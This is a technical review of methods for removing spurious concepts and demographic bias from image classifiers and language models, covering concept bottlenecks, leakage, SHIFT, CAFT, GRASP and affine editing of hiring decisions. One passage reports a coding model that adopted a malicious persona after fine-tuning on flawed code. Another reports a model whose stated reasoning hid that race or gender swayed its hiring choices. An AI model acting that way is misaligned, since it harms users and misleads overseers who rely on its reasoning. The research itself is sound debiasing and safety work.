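Whole-object masks alone provided about four fifths of the gain on ImageNet-A and nine tenths on ObjectNet. The extra two points from concept masks on ImageNet-A are uncertain, because concept masks reached only 24.1% in another test of the same network. Concept masks had a clearer advantage on ordinary images, where whole-object masks lowered accuracy.

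The gains extended to classes that were not in the fine-tuning data. Averaged over four networks, accuracy on ImageNet-A rose by 8.0 points for these classes and by 7.3 points for the classes that were. The networks apparently learned to rely less on backgrounds in general.

Like the pixel penalty, this method cannot deal with a colour cast, because a network can use the cast while its heatmap stays inside the mask.

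### Naming bad concepts or good ones

Elisha and colleagues also tested the reward and the penalty separately. Removing one term at a time from the full method gave these accuracies for ViT-B, where ImageNet-R contains art, cartoons and sculptures:

| Training | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 16.1% | 35.1% | 33.8% |
| Full method | 24.1% | 42.3% | 36.3% |
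| No reward inside the mask | 24.1% | 42.1% | 34.4% |
| No penalty outside the mask | 19.1% | 41.7% | 35.1% |

On ImageNet-A, the penalty produced most of the gain, and the reward added nothing. Naming the good concepts was still necessary, because the method used them to identify which areas to penalise. The reward mattered more for art, where backgrounds are often plain. On ObjectNet, either term alone was nearly enough.

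This approach does not require a list of shortcuts, but it also suppresses valid features that nobody has named, so the list of good concepts has to be fairly complete. When Elisha and colleagues raised their thresholds and kept only 694 concepts, accuracy on ImageNet-A fell from about 28% to 24.6%. Lowering the thresholds to allow 2,435 concepts also reduced accuracy, to 25.1%, presumably because many of the additional concepts were unreliable.

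In *Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts*, Wang, Jabbour and colleagues deal with incomplete lists of known concepts by letting the model also use other features. These features can recover useful information, but they may include the shortcut.

Researchers can also disagree about which concepts are good. Elisha and colleagues suggest that water can help a network recognise a duck, and they count this as an advantage of concepts over masks of the whole object. In Waterbirds, however, water is the spurious concept, so a language model that proposes "water" for ducks would encourage the bias that CReg and DISC try to remove. Whether water is a valid reason depends on where people will use the classifier, which a language model cannot infer from the class name alone.

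Penalizing a named concept is the more precise correction when the developer knows the shortcut and has suitable pictures of it. Rewarding good concepts makes more sense when the shortcuts are unknown but experts agree on the valid signs, as with many diseases. Elisha and colleagues recommend that experts curate the concept lists for medical and satellite images, where a general language model's concepts may be imprecise or incomplete. Their segmentation model also misses parts more often when they cover less than 2% of an image, so someone would probably still need to mark signs as small as microaneurysms by hand.

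## Removing concepts from concept bottleneck models

To correct an ordinary network, a developer first has to estimate where the spurious concept lies in its activations. A *concept bottleneck model* instead computes a separate score for each named concept. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) describes such a model as f(g(x)), where g maps an input x to the concept scores and f predicts the label from those scores alone.

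For bird photographs, Koh and colleagues used 112 concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape, and a single linear layer that chose among 200 species. Their best bottleneck model misclassified 19.9%, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. On knee X-rays, a bottleneck model with ten clinical concepts was slightly more accurate than the ordinary one. A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can overwrite the bone spur score and get a new prediction.

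### Why deletion looks easy

Suppose a bottleneck model scores three concepts from 0 to 1 and computes

cow score = 2 × horns − 2 × hump + 3 × grass

The model predicts "cow" if the cow score is positive and "camel" otherwise. A camel on grass has scores of 0.1 for horns, 0.9 for hump and 1 for grass. The cow score is 0.2 − 1.8 + 3 = 1.4, so the model predicts "cow". If the developer sets the weight on grass to zero, the cow score becomes −1.6 and the model predicts "camel".

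The developer did not have to compute a CAV or retrain anything, because the sensitivity to the grass score is that score's weight. But the deletion removes the influence of grass only if the scores for horns and hump contain no information about grass.

### Leakage

*Leakage* is information in a concept score that goes beyond the concept in its name. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives a formal definition. If C is the true value of a concept, Ĉ the model's score for it and Y the label, the score leaks information about the label when

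I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Here, I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A score can leak information about another concept in the same way.

Suppose the cow model also scores "four legs". Every cow and camel has four legs, so the concept can't help tell them apart, but suppose its score averages 0.95 on grass and 0.85 on sand. If the developer deletes "grass" and retrains the final layer, a weight of 30 on "four legs" gives photographs with grass 3 extra points on average, the same as before. A weight of 0.3 on each of 100 concepts whose scores are also 0.1 higher on grass has the same effect and is much harder to notice.

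In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a model to score two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on images of handwritten digits that included no fours or fives. They then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only these scores. The true concept values were "no" for every image, so accuracy should have been 50%, but the second network reached 69%. A score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", and this distance differs between, for example, a 9 and a 0.

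Rounding the scores to yes or no removes much of this information. In a similar test in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), rounding brought accuracy on uninformative concepts back to about 50%. But Mahinpei and colleagues warn that even a modest number of yes/no concepts can together reveal more about an image than expected.

Deleting a concept can also make leakage more likely. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues built a task that depended on three independent concepts but gave the model labels for only two. A network given the true values of those two reached an AUC of 0.875. The bottleneck model, whose two parts were trained together, reached 0.999 because its scores for the two concepts also encoded the third. Retraining the whole model after deleting a predictive concept likewise rewards it for encoding the missing concept in the remaining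 scores.

Concept scores can therefore still reveal spurious information even when the list contains no spurious concepts. *Constructing Concept-based Models to Mitigate Spurious Correlations with Minimal Human Effort* (Kim, Wang and Qiu, 2024) scored the Waterbirds images for 112 concepts that describe only the bird. A classifier could predict the background with 72.8% accuracy from CLIP's scores, but with only 53.0% accuracy from those of a model trained on yes/no concept labels. Worst-group accuracy on the bird task was 31.6% with CLIP's scores and 85.0% with the trained model's. CLIP may associate seabird features with the sea, or its continuous scores may leak more information about the background. The comparison changed both the source and the type of the scores, so it cannot separate these explanations.

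Some models represent each concept by a vector, which has even more room for other information. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) found that one such model's vectors predicted bird species better than its displayed scores did, by 5.3 or 16.3 percentage points depending on the setting. Someone who read only the scores would miss that information.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary because real concept lists are rarely complete. With only 22 bird concepts, a model without leakage was 47.6% accurate. A model with 500 additional unnamed activations reached 73.3%, and still used the named concepts properly when people corrected them. This is a good argument for allowing leakage to improve accuracy, but it does little to reassure a developer who wants to delete a concept, since unnamed activations can encode a shortcut as easily as a valid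 feature. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that concerns about shortcuts are legitimate, but considers shortcuts a problem of neural networks in general.

### Gender bias in photographs of activities

Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, tested whether deleting concepts reduces gender bias. They used 20,792 photographs from ImSitu of people doing things such as frying or pedalling, and the model had to choose among 200 activities. Men appeared in 51.9% of the photographs overall, but the more common gender in each activity appeared in an average of 61.5% of its photographs.

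GPT-3, a language model, generated the concepts, and filtering left 1,976 of them, mostly objects and places. CLIP scored each image for each concept. A linear layer, trained with a penalty that pushed most of its weights to zero, then predicted the activity from these scores.

The fairness measure, *bias amplification*, compares how accurately a person's gender can be guessed from two sources, without seeing the photograph. The first is the activity that the model predicted. The second is the true activity, after the researchers have randomly changed enough labels to make them as inaccurate as the model's predictions. If guesses from the predicted activity are right 68% of the time and guesses from the altered labels are right 60% of the time, the model amplifies bias by 8 points. If the model's errors were random, the score would be zero.

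The table includes an ordinary classifier trained on CLIP's image features. "Sparse" is the bottleneck model described above, and "top-k" sets all but the k highest concept scores for each image to zero. In adversarial training, a second network learns to predict gender from the model's output, while the model learns to prevent this and still predict the activity.

| Model | Accuracy | Bias amplification |
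|---|---|---|
| CLIP without further training | 30.74% | 7.12 |
| Ordinary classifier | 44.10% | 8.68 |
| Ordinary classifier, adversarial | 42.83% | 7.21 |
| Sparse bottleneck | 41.51% | 8.19 |
| Sparse bottleneck, adversarial | 40.06% | 6.87 |
| Top-k bottleneck | 43.35% | 7.84 |
| Top-k bottleneck, adversarial | 42.69% | 6.29 |

The bottleneck alone reduced the bias only slightly, although few of its concepts were related to gender. One photograph of someone frying suggests that this is because many weak contributions add up. The concepts that contributed most to the score were relevant, such as "a stove" and "a kitchen", but the weakest 307 of the 332 contributing concepts together counted for about as much as the strongest eight. When Tong and colleagues kept only the top 25, the model's answer changed from "frying" to "cooking".

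The top-k filter limits these small contributions without requiring gender labels. With k = 30, accuracy was 37.5%, compared with about 12% for a sparse model that used 31 concepts on average. Larger values of k increased both accuracy and bias.

Tong and colleagues report a 28% reduction in bias, which matches the fall from 8.68 for the ordinary classifier to 6.29 for the best bottleneck model. Adversarial training alone brought the ordinary classifier down to 7.21, so more than half of that fall does not depend on concepts. The scores are averages of five runs with no reported measure of spread, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

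#### Deleting the gendered concepts

To find the concepts to delete, Tong and colleagues trained the bottleneck model to predict gender and looked at its largest weights. For men these included "a necktie" and "a surgeon", and for women "a blouse" and "a nurse". But "clay" and "a mat" also ranked among the ten most male concepts, and "a goal" among the ten most female. The researchers also asked a language model to rate how gendered each concept was, which produced a list of 46.

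When they deleted the gendered concepts and retrained the final layer, bias did not decrease. They suggest that the new weights picked up gender from the remaining concepts, just as the retrained cow model could pick up grass from "four legs".

They then kept the original weights and set the unwanted concepts' scores to zero only at prediction time. Deleting the 50 most gendered concepts lowered bias amplification by 0.5 points, and deleting the language model's 46 concepts lowered it by 0.3. Accuracy fell by about 0.6 points. The original layer had learned its weights while "necktie" was available, so extracting gender from other scores would have helped it less during training. The small gain suggests that it still did so to some extent.

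### Retraining with an expert's feedback

Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, also found that deleting concepts and then retraining as usual is not enough. Their method, CBDebug, uses the deleted concepts to change the training data. An expert marks which of the model's concepts are spurious. CBDebug records how strongly each training image scored on these concepts, then deletes them. It uses the scores as estimated confounder labels.

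The next step gives each image a weight. CBDebug makes a copy of the data in which it shuffles the class labels at random, which breaks any link between the class and the marked concepts. It then trains a classifier to tell real pairs of scores and labels from shuffled ones. If η is the estimated probability that a pair came from the shuffled copy, the image's weight is

u = η / (1 − η)

For the 1,000 photographs of cows and camels, cows on grass make up 49% of the real pairs but only 25% of the shuffled pairs. A cow on grass therefore gets a weight of 0.25 / 0.49 ≈ 0.51, and a cow on sand gets 0.25 / 0.01 = 25. Each of the four groups then has a total weight of 250, so grass no longer predicts the animal.

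Ten photographs with a weight of 25 each can make training unstable. CBDebug therefore also alters low-weight images. It pastes in patches that show the deleted concepts or blends in generated pictures of them, as DISC does with its concept bank.

Enouen and Galhotra tested two kinds of model. PIP-Net learns its concepts as types of image patch, while Post-hoc CBM uses CLIP to score concepts described in words. The "experts" were six graduate students in computer science, who marked concepts for two tasks, Waterbirds and the cats and dogs of MetaShift. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

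| Method | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Deletion only | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Deletion, ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| ProtoPDebug | 71.6% | 52.4% | – | – |
| CBDebug, weights only | 74.2% | 56.1% | 55.6% | 87.3% |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

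ProtoPDebug, an earlier method for patch-based models, penalises the network for responding to patches like those the user marked.

Deletion alone hurt Post-hoc CBM, probably because it used only about 10 to 30 concepts, so few were left. CBDebug's largest gain was 26 points on Waterbirds, but worst-group accuracy was still about what guessing between two classes would give, with a standard deviation of 16 points. The gains for PIP-Net were smaller, but it started much higher on Waterbirds.

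When two students marked the same model, their agreement about patches averaged 98% on Waterbirds and 82% on MetaShift. Their agreement about concepts in words averaged only 51% and 45%.

Enouen and Galhotra also tested Post-hoc CBM with a language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, in place of the students. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds reached 58.3%. On CelebA it rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. On skin lesions, the AUC rose from 39.3% to 58.0%, again with a large spread between runs.

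### Why retraining helped in one study and failed in the other

Both studies found that a shortcut can return after ordinary retraining. In Post-hoc CBM, the original model's main concepts for landbirds included "forest" and "tree". After deletion and ordinary retraining, they included "bamboo", which a person could spot and delete in a second round. On ImSitu, gender seems to have returned through concepts whose names had no obvious connection to gender, so further rounds of deletion would probably not have helped.

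Tong and colleagues deleted concepts but left the link between gender and activity in the training photographs, so any leaked information about gender still helped the model reduce its training loss. The main difference is that CBDebug reweights the training data to weaken such links. In the cow example, "four legs" still has a higher score on grass after reweighting, but giving it a large weight no longer improves the predictions. Adversarial training, which reduced bias on ImSitu, also penalizes the model for using gender information, whichever concept contains it.

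This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested both approaches on the same data. Waterbirds has two classes and a very strong shortcut, while ImSitu has 200 classes with a moderate imbalance in each. Enouen and Galhotra had also put words for likely shortcuts, such as "beach" and "forest", into the concept list, so users could mark them. The list included "female-face" and "male-face", which may explain why CBDebug helped with gender on CelebA. The metrics also differ, since worst-group accuracy measures errors and bias amplification measures how much the predictions reveal about gender.

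Reweighting might also be insufficient on ImSitu. Tong and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained on balanced data still made unfair predictions. A direct test would be to reweight the ImSitu photographs using the scores for "necktie", "blouse" and similar concepts, retrain the final layer and measure bias amplification again.

### Who chooses the concepts

*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) lists several possible explanations for leakage, including entangled concepts and a bottleneck too small for the information that the task requires. Some of the remedies it describes add unnamed concepts or a direct path from the image to the label, so that the model is less likely to encode extra information in the named concepts' scores. However, a direct path gives the model another way to use a concept that a developer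 has deleted. It can also make leakage look less severe than it is. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one model had almost no measured leakage because it predicted the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

The survey also claims that yes/no scores leak considerably more than continuous ones, citing Mahinpei and colleagues, whose results suggest the opposite.

Sinha and Zhang describe a trade-off between trust and cost in choosing concepts. If people choose and label the concepts, they have more control over what the model uses, but the labelling is expensive. A model that learns its own concepts from the task doesn't need these labels, but it can learn shortcuts in the data as concepts. Sinha and Zhang cite a model trained on dashboard-camera footage whose concepts mostly represented the background and ignored red lights.

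Language models reduce the cost, but they can propose gendered concepts even in response to neutral prompts, as GPT-3 did for ImSitu. Kim, Wang and Qiu try to filter out such concepts automatically. Their method has a model describe every training image, finds words in the descriptions that are strongly correlated with a class, and drops any proposed concept that resembles one of them. A model that can interpret images then labels each image yes or no for each remaining concept.

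On MetaShift, the filter flagged the known shortcuts "bed", "couch", "bench" and "bike", and worst-group accuracy was 78.0%, compared with 62.1% for ordinary training. It also flagged "leash", which a developer might want to keep because dogs wear leashes far more often than cats do.

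## Gender, race and identity concepts in language models

In text, the concept a model should ignore is often a protected attribute, such as a person's gender, race, religion or disability. A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and computes a list of activations for each token in every layer. Averaging these lists over the tokens gives one list for the whole text, called an *embedding*. A developer can compute a CAV from embeddings in the same way as from an image network's activations. However, signs of identity rarely appear in a fixed place in a text. A name or pronoun in a biography may reveal gender, and the dialect of a tweet may suggest race.

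### Finding identity concepts in embeddings

In *Evaluating Concept Discovery Methods for Sensitive Attributes in Language Models* (2025), Schröder, Schulz and Hammer compared three ways of finding such concepts: a CAV from logistic regression, a concept bottleneck model, and a *bias subspace*. The bias subspace needs only a short list of words for each group. The researcher averages the embeddings of each group's words and subtracts the mean over all groups. With two groups, this gives half the difference between the group means, so it is in effect a pattern direction computed from a word list.

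The table gives F1 scores for the first two methods, depending on whether they learned the concepts from the test dataset or from other datasets:

| Test data | CAV, same dataset | CAV, other datasets | Bottleneck, same dataset | Bottleneck, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| Online comments | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| Stereotyped sentences | – | 0.37 | – | 0.45 |
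| Tweets | – | 0.08 | – | 0.005 |

The result for tweets arose because the methods had learned to detect mentions of race, while the labels recorded whether the author wrote in African American English. The drop for biographies is more worrying, because the concept, gender, stayed the same. Part of it may come from the threshold that turns scores into yes/no labels. If all the scores shift in a new dataset, a CAV can still rank the texts well but label many of them wrongly.

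CAVs and bottleneck models worked best for the groups most common in the training data, while bias subspaces worked better for marginalised groups than for majority groups. Schröder and colleagues conclude that none of the methods gave convincing results without further work.

### Testing abusive-language classifiers

CAVs can still help compare trained classifiers. Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, studied how abusive-language classifiers respond when protected groups are described with negative words, such as "disgusting". These words are a valid warning sign of abuse but do not prove it, since a person may use them to object to an insult. A classifier that ignores context could flag people for describing the discrimination they face.

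The researchers tested three classifiers built on the language model RoBERTa, each named after its training data. They measured each classifier's accuracy at every possible decision threshold on 280 sentences that contained the concept, half of which were hateful. Their measure of over-reliance is 1 minus the average of these accuracies. A classifier that gives every sentence the same probability scores 0.5.

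They then computed the TCAV score and a *magnitude*, which is the sum of the positive sensitivities divided by the number of inputs:

| Classifier | Over-reliance | TCAV score | Magnitude | Magnitude for random concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Jigsaw | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| TweetEval | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

Jigsaw and TweetEval have the same TCAV score, but the magnitude shows that TweetEval responds much more strongly.

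Nejadgholi and colleagues conclude that their CAV measures can replace a specially written set of test sentences. Their second experiment, on negative descriptions of unprotected groups such as doctors, gives this conclusion less support. For words of anger, Civil Comments and TweetEval had almost the same over-reliance, at 0.35 and 0.36, but their magnitudes were 0.02 and 0.17. A developer who looked only at the magnitudes would have greatly overestimated how safe Civil Comments was.

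### SHIFT: switching off features about gender

These tests detect a problem but do not correct it. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced a correction called SHIFT and tested it on a classifier that distinguishes professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so there were no female professors or male nurses to reweight.

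SHIFT relies on *sparse autoencoders*, which are networks trained to reproduce a layer's activations accurately as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. This training tends to produce features that people can interpret.

In symbols, the activations a become

a = Σᵢ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε

where vᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is how active it is, b is a constant and ε is the part that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. This last part accounted for 1–15% of the variance in Pythia-70M, the small language model that Marks and colleagues used. Nobody has to name a concept before the autoencoder learns its direction, unlike with a CAV.

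The correction has four steps:

1. Estimate how much the classifier's output would change if each feature were zero, and keep the features with large effects.
2. Have a person interpret these features by reading the texts that activate them most.
3. Set the features that are irrelevant to the profession to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same biographies.

The first step averages the gradient at ten points between a feature's actual value and zero, then multiplies the average by the size of the change. This is close to the sum along a path described earlier for RR-ClArC, but SHIFT uses these gradients only to find the features. It then removes (ablates) the features from the activations and does not penalise sensitivity.

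The first step left 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women. The table gives results on biographies with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The middle column shows how often the prediction matched the person's gender, which should be 50%:

| Method | Profession correct | Prediction matches gender | Worst group accuracy |
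|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT with retraining nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data, although it never used a biography of a female professor or a male nurse. The method worked poorly with neurons in place of features. The researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons, and even choosing them with the help of gender labels left most of the bias in place.

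It is surprising that retraining worked, because bias returned through leakage when developers retrained bottleneck models after deleting concepts. Here gender still predicted the profession perfectly, so any remaining trace of it would have helped the classifier. SHIFT probably did better because it removed features inside the language model, before later layers could spread the features' information to other activations.

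The test covered only two professions and one small model. The people who judged the features had also designed the experiment, so they knew to look for gender. Someone who did not expect a particular bias might make more mistakes.

### Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning

Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes a concept during training. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) describes CAFT as projecting labelled concept directions out of the activations. Later layers never receive the information along those directions, so the model cannot use it to reduce its training loss. Like SHIFT, CAFT ablates the concept and adds no penalty. It does not stop the model from encoding the concept in other directions.

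The results that Gilligan-Lee and colleagues give for CAFT concern an unwanted persona, not a protected attribute. After fine-tuning on code with hidden security flaws, a coding model with 32 billion parameters also gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, as if it had adopted the persona of a malicious programmer. The aim was to teach the model to write the flawed code without the persona. CAFT found the persona's directions with either principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, or a sparse autoencoder:

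| Training | Misaligned answers | Flawed code |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT, sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP | 0.0% | 92.3% |

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, who developed GRASP, argue that CAFT removes too much, because the original model may have good uses for the concept. GRASP only prevents fine-tuning from making the model rely more on the concept. The figures for CAFT seem to come from its original publication, so differences in training may explain part of the gap.

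GRASP fine-tunes the model twice. After the first round, it finds the input direction v and the output direction u that dominate the change in each weight matrix. It then discards the changes and starts again, replacing each gradient matrix G with

G′ = G − (uᵀGv) uvᵀ

Suppose u and v are both (1, 0) and G has rows (5, 1) and (2, 3). GRASP replaces the 5 with 0 and keeps the rest. For a weight matrix W, uᵀWv measures how strongly the layer's output along u responds to its input along v. GRASP keeps this kind of single-layer sensitivity near its original value, so it is closer to a sensitivity penalty than CAFT is. However, it imposes a fixed constraint instead of adding a term to the loss, and it does not measure how the final output responds.

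GRASP requires no labels because it assumes that the unwanted concept causes one large, consistent change while the task causes many smaller ones. If the task is simple, it may cause the largest change. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest that developers inspect the directions before removing them.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model on posts about personal finance, 70% of them right-leaning and the rest neutral. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics from 0.336 to 0.473. Projecting GRASP's directions out of the activations during training, as CAFT does, reduced it only to 0.459, while GRASP itself reduced it to 0.397. They also report that GRASP improved the financial advice, but it did so only relative to ordinary fine-tuning. The content of the advice scored 1.69 out of 5 before fine-tuning, 0.77 after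 ordinary fine-tuning and 0.99 with GRASP.

### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested a correction on a task where protected attributes clearly matter. They asked language models to decide which applicants to interview, using 111 real résumés from information technology. They changed only the names, to suggest a Black or white, male or female applicant.

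Every prompt told the model to avoid bias, in one of four wordings. This worked with a simple prompt, where the interview rates of Black and white applicants differed by at most about two percentage points. When the prompt also included a real company's name and location and a description of its culture from its careers page, the gap for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 points. With Meta's description, the gaps for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash were between 6 and 9 points. The models favoured Black applicants over white ones and, by smaller margins, women over men. Removing phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

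Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 résumés where Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed.

Karvonen and Marks corrected four open models with *affine concept editing*, which ablates the concept at prediction time and involves no training. For each attribute, they ran artificial prompts about the two groups through the model and computed the difference between the mean activations. They divided each entry by the standard deviation of that activation and scaled the result to length 1, which gave a direction u. The edit changes the activations a of every token in every layer to

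a′ = a − (a · u − b) u

where b is halfway between the two groups' average positions along u. If prompts about men average 3 along u and prompts about women average 1, every edited token gets 2. P-ClArC uses the same formula with the average of clean images as its reference point. Language models have no equivalent of a clean image for gender, so the midpoint is a sensible choice. Setting the component to zero instead left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

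The edit does not erase all linear information about the attribute, because dividing by the standard deviations turns u away from the pattern direction. For example, if the group means differ by (2, 1) and the standard deviations are 2 and 1, u points along (1, 1), and the edited means still differ by (0.5, −0.5). Karvonen and Marks aimed for equal decisions rather than complete erasure. By that standard the edit worked well, since the gaps were usually below one percentage point and always below 2.5.

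Debiasing lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. In settings without bias, it changed the share of applicants accepted by at most 1.8 points.

A company that uses a commercial model over the internet usually cannot make this correction, because it can change the prompt but not the activations.

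### Colleges and other proxies

A résumé can reveal race even without a name. Karvonen and Marks anonymised résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. The models favoured graduates of Howard and Morehouse, both historically Black colleges, over graduates of Georgetown and Emory.

Colleges also differ in prestige and other respects, so this gap alone does not prove that the models responded to race. The edit provides better evidence, because it greatly reduced the gap even though the researchers had computed the race direction from prompts unrelated to these colleges. The direction therefore covers more than names, though it could still include something related to race, such as social class.

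A race direction found in one setting does not always reduce bias in another. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) identified the part of the activations that represents race in college admissions and used it to correct hiring decisions. The correction reduced Gemma's bias score from 7.28 to 2.67 but had no meaningful effect on LLaMA 3.2. They conclude that models represent race differently for different decisions.

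The studies disagree partly because they edited different models in different ways. Karvonen and Marks used larger models and edited every layer, which gives a correction more chances to act on the concept. Nguyen and Tan point out that a correction can work by disturbing only part of a model's representation of race. This may explain why directions transferred better in the hiring studies than in the detection tests by Schröder and colleagues.

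### From a fair test to fair use

A model that treats applicants equally in a test may not do so in use. Karvonen and Marks found that models that appeared unbiased with simple prompts became biased once the prompt described a company. Tests can also exaggerate bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), which tested six small models, warns that short profiles with explicit fields for race and gender probably produce larger effects than full résumés.

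Racial and gender bias in hiring also differs between generations of models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) audited 14 models with 24,024 pairs of applications each. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, strongly favoured white and male applicants. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, favoured Black applicants, and GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant bias by race or gender.

Other recent tests still find bias. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports that five of seven models favoured women on the résumés that Karvonen and Marks used. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) says the direction of the bias may depend on the wording of the task, and cites a study in which ChatGPT's evaluations reproduced the gendered language of job advertisements.

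Affine editing gives both groups the same value along u, so the same method applies whichever group the model favours. A correction that added points for one group would have to be reversed when the bias favoured that group instead. The developer still has to compute new directions for each model.

The finding that GPT-5.4-mini was unbiased covers only one standard prompt, which asked for "yes" or "no". Adding a company description substantially changed the earlier results, so an employer should repeat the test with its own prompts and applications. Karvonen and Marks did not test their correction under real conditions either. They used few detailed job descriptions and compared only Black with white applicants and men with women, so their results do not cover age or disability.

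A model can also make the same decision about two people for different reasons. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describe two loan applicants who differ only in their protected group. The model approves both but counts debt more heavily against one of them. A test that compares only the decisions would find no bias, but this heavier weighting could lead the model to reject an applicant with slightly more debt. Comparing the model's scores for "yes" and "no", as well as its answers, would reveal some of these cases.

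### Why few methods penalise the gradient

SHIFT, CAFT and affine editing all ablate the unwanted concept. The concept loss for hate speech described earlier acts on gradients in a language model, but it was meant to make the model more sensitive to implicit hate. Recent work on large language models doesn't seem to include a gradient penalty that reduces a model's sensitivity to an unwanted concept.

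Two related methods use sensitivity only to decide which parts of a model to edit. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) uses gradients to find neurons that contribute to stereotyped guesses about a person's group, then changes their activations. *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (2026) ranks attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between tokens, by how strongly they respond when the gender in a sentence changes. It then modifies the highest-ranked heads at prediction time.

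The amount of computation required is probably one reason. To train with a gradient penalty, a developer has to compute the gradient of the output and then differentiate that gradient with respect to the weights. RR-ClArC limits this computation by penalising one layer near the end of the network. Information about race or gender can appear at many tokens and in many layers, so a penalty that covered as much of the model as affine editing does would need gradients through almost all of it.

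The developer must also choose an output to penalise. For a hiring decision, this could be the difference between the scores for "yes" and "no", but a long written answer has no single score of this kind.

Affine editing takes much less computation than GRASP or SHIFT. It computes the group means once, then needs only a dot product and a subtraction for each attribute, token and layer. GRASP trains the model twice, which roughly doubles the computation needed for fine-tuning. SHIFT requires sparse autoencoders, which take a lot of computation to train, though developers can reuse them for other tasks on the same model. SHIFT also requires someone to interpret the features. Interpreting 67 of them was manageable for a small classifier with two classes, but a larger model with a harder task could have far more.

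## Five correction methods on the same biased data

Delzer and Bender compared two methods that depend on a CAV, RR-ClArC and P-ClArC, with three that don't: Group DRO, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) and Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD). All five methods started from the same biased networks, and most of the datasets contained very few exceptions to the bias.

### Nine biased networks

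The comparison used five datasets, each with two classes and one spurious concept:

| Dataset | Task | Spurious concept |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Is the small square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Is the person smiling? | Opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Is the person blond? | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Does the tissue contain breast cancer metastases? | Colour cast of the hospital's images |
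| Follicles | Is the ovarian follicle at an early stage or growing? | Size of the follicle |

Delzer and Bender made two 1,000-image versions of every dataset except Follicles. The symmetric version has the same mix as the cow and camel photographs, with ten exceptions in each class. In the asymmetric version, only one class is biased. For cows and camels, this would mean 490 cows on grass, 10 cows on sand (the only small group), 250 camels on grass and 250 camels on sand. Sand is then a cue for camels, but the network has to use the animal itself to classify images on grass.

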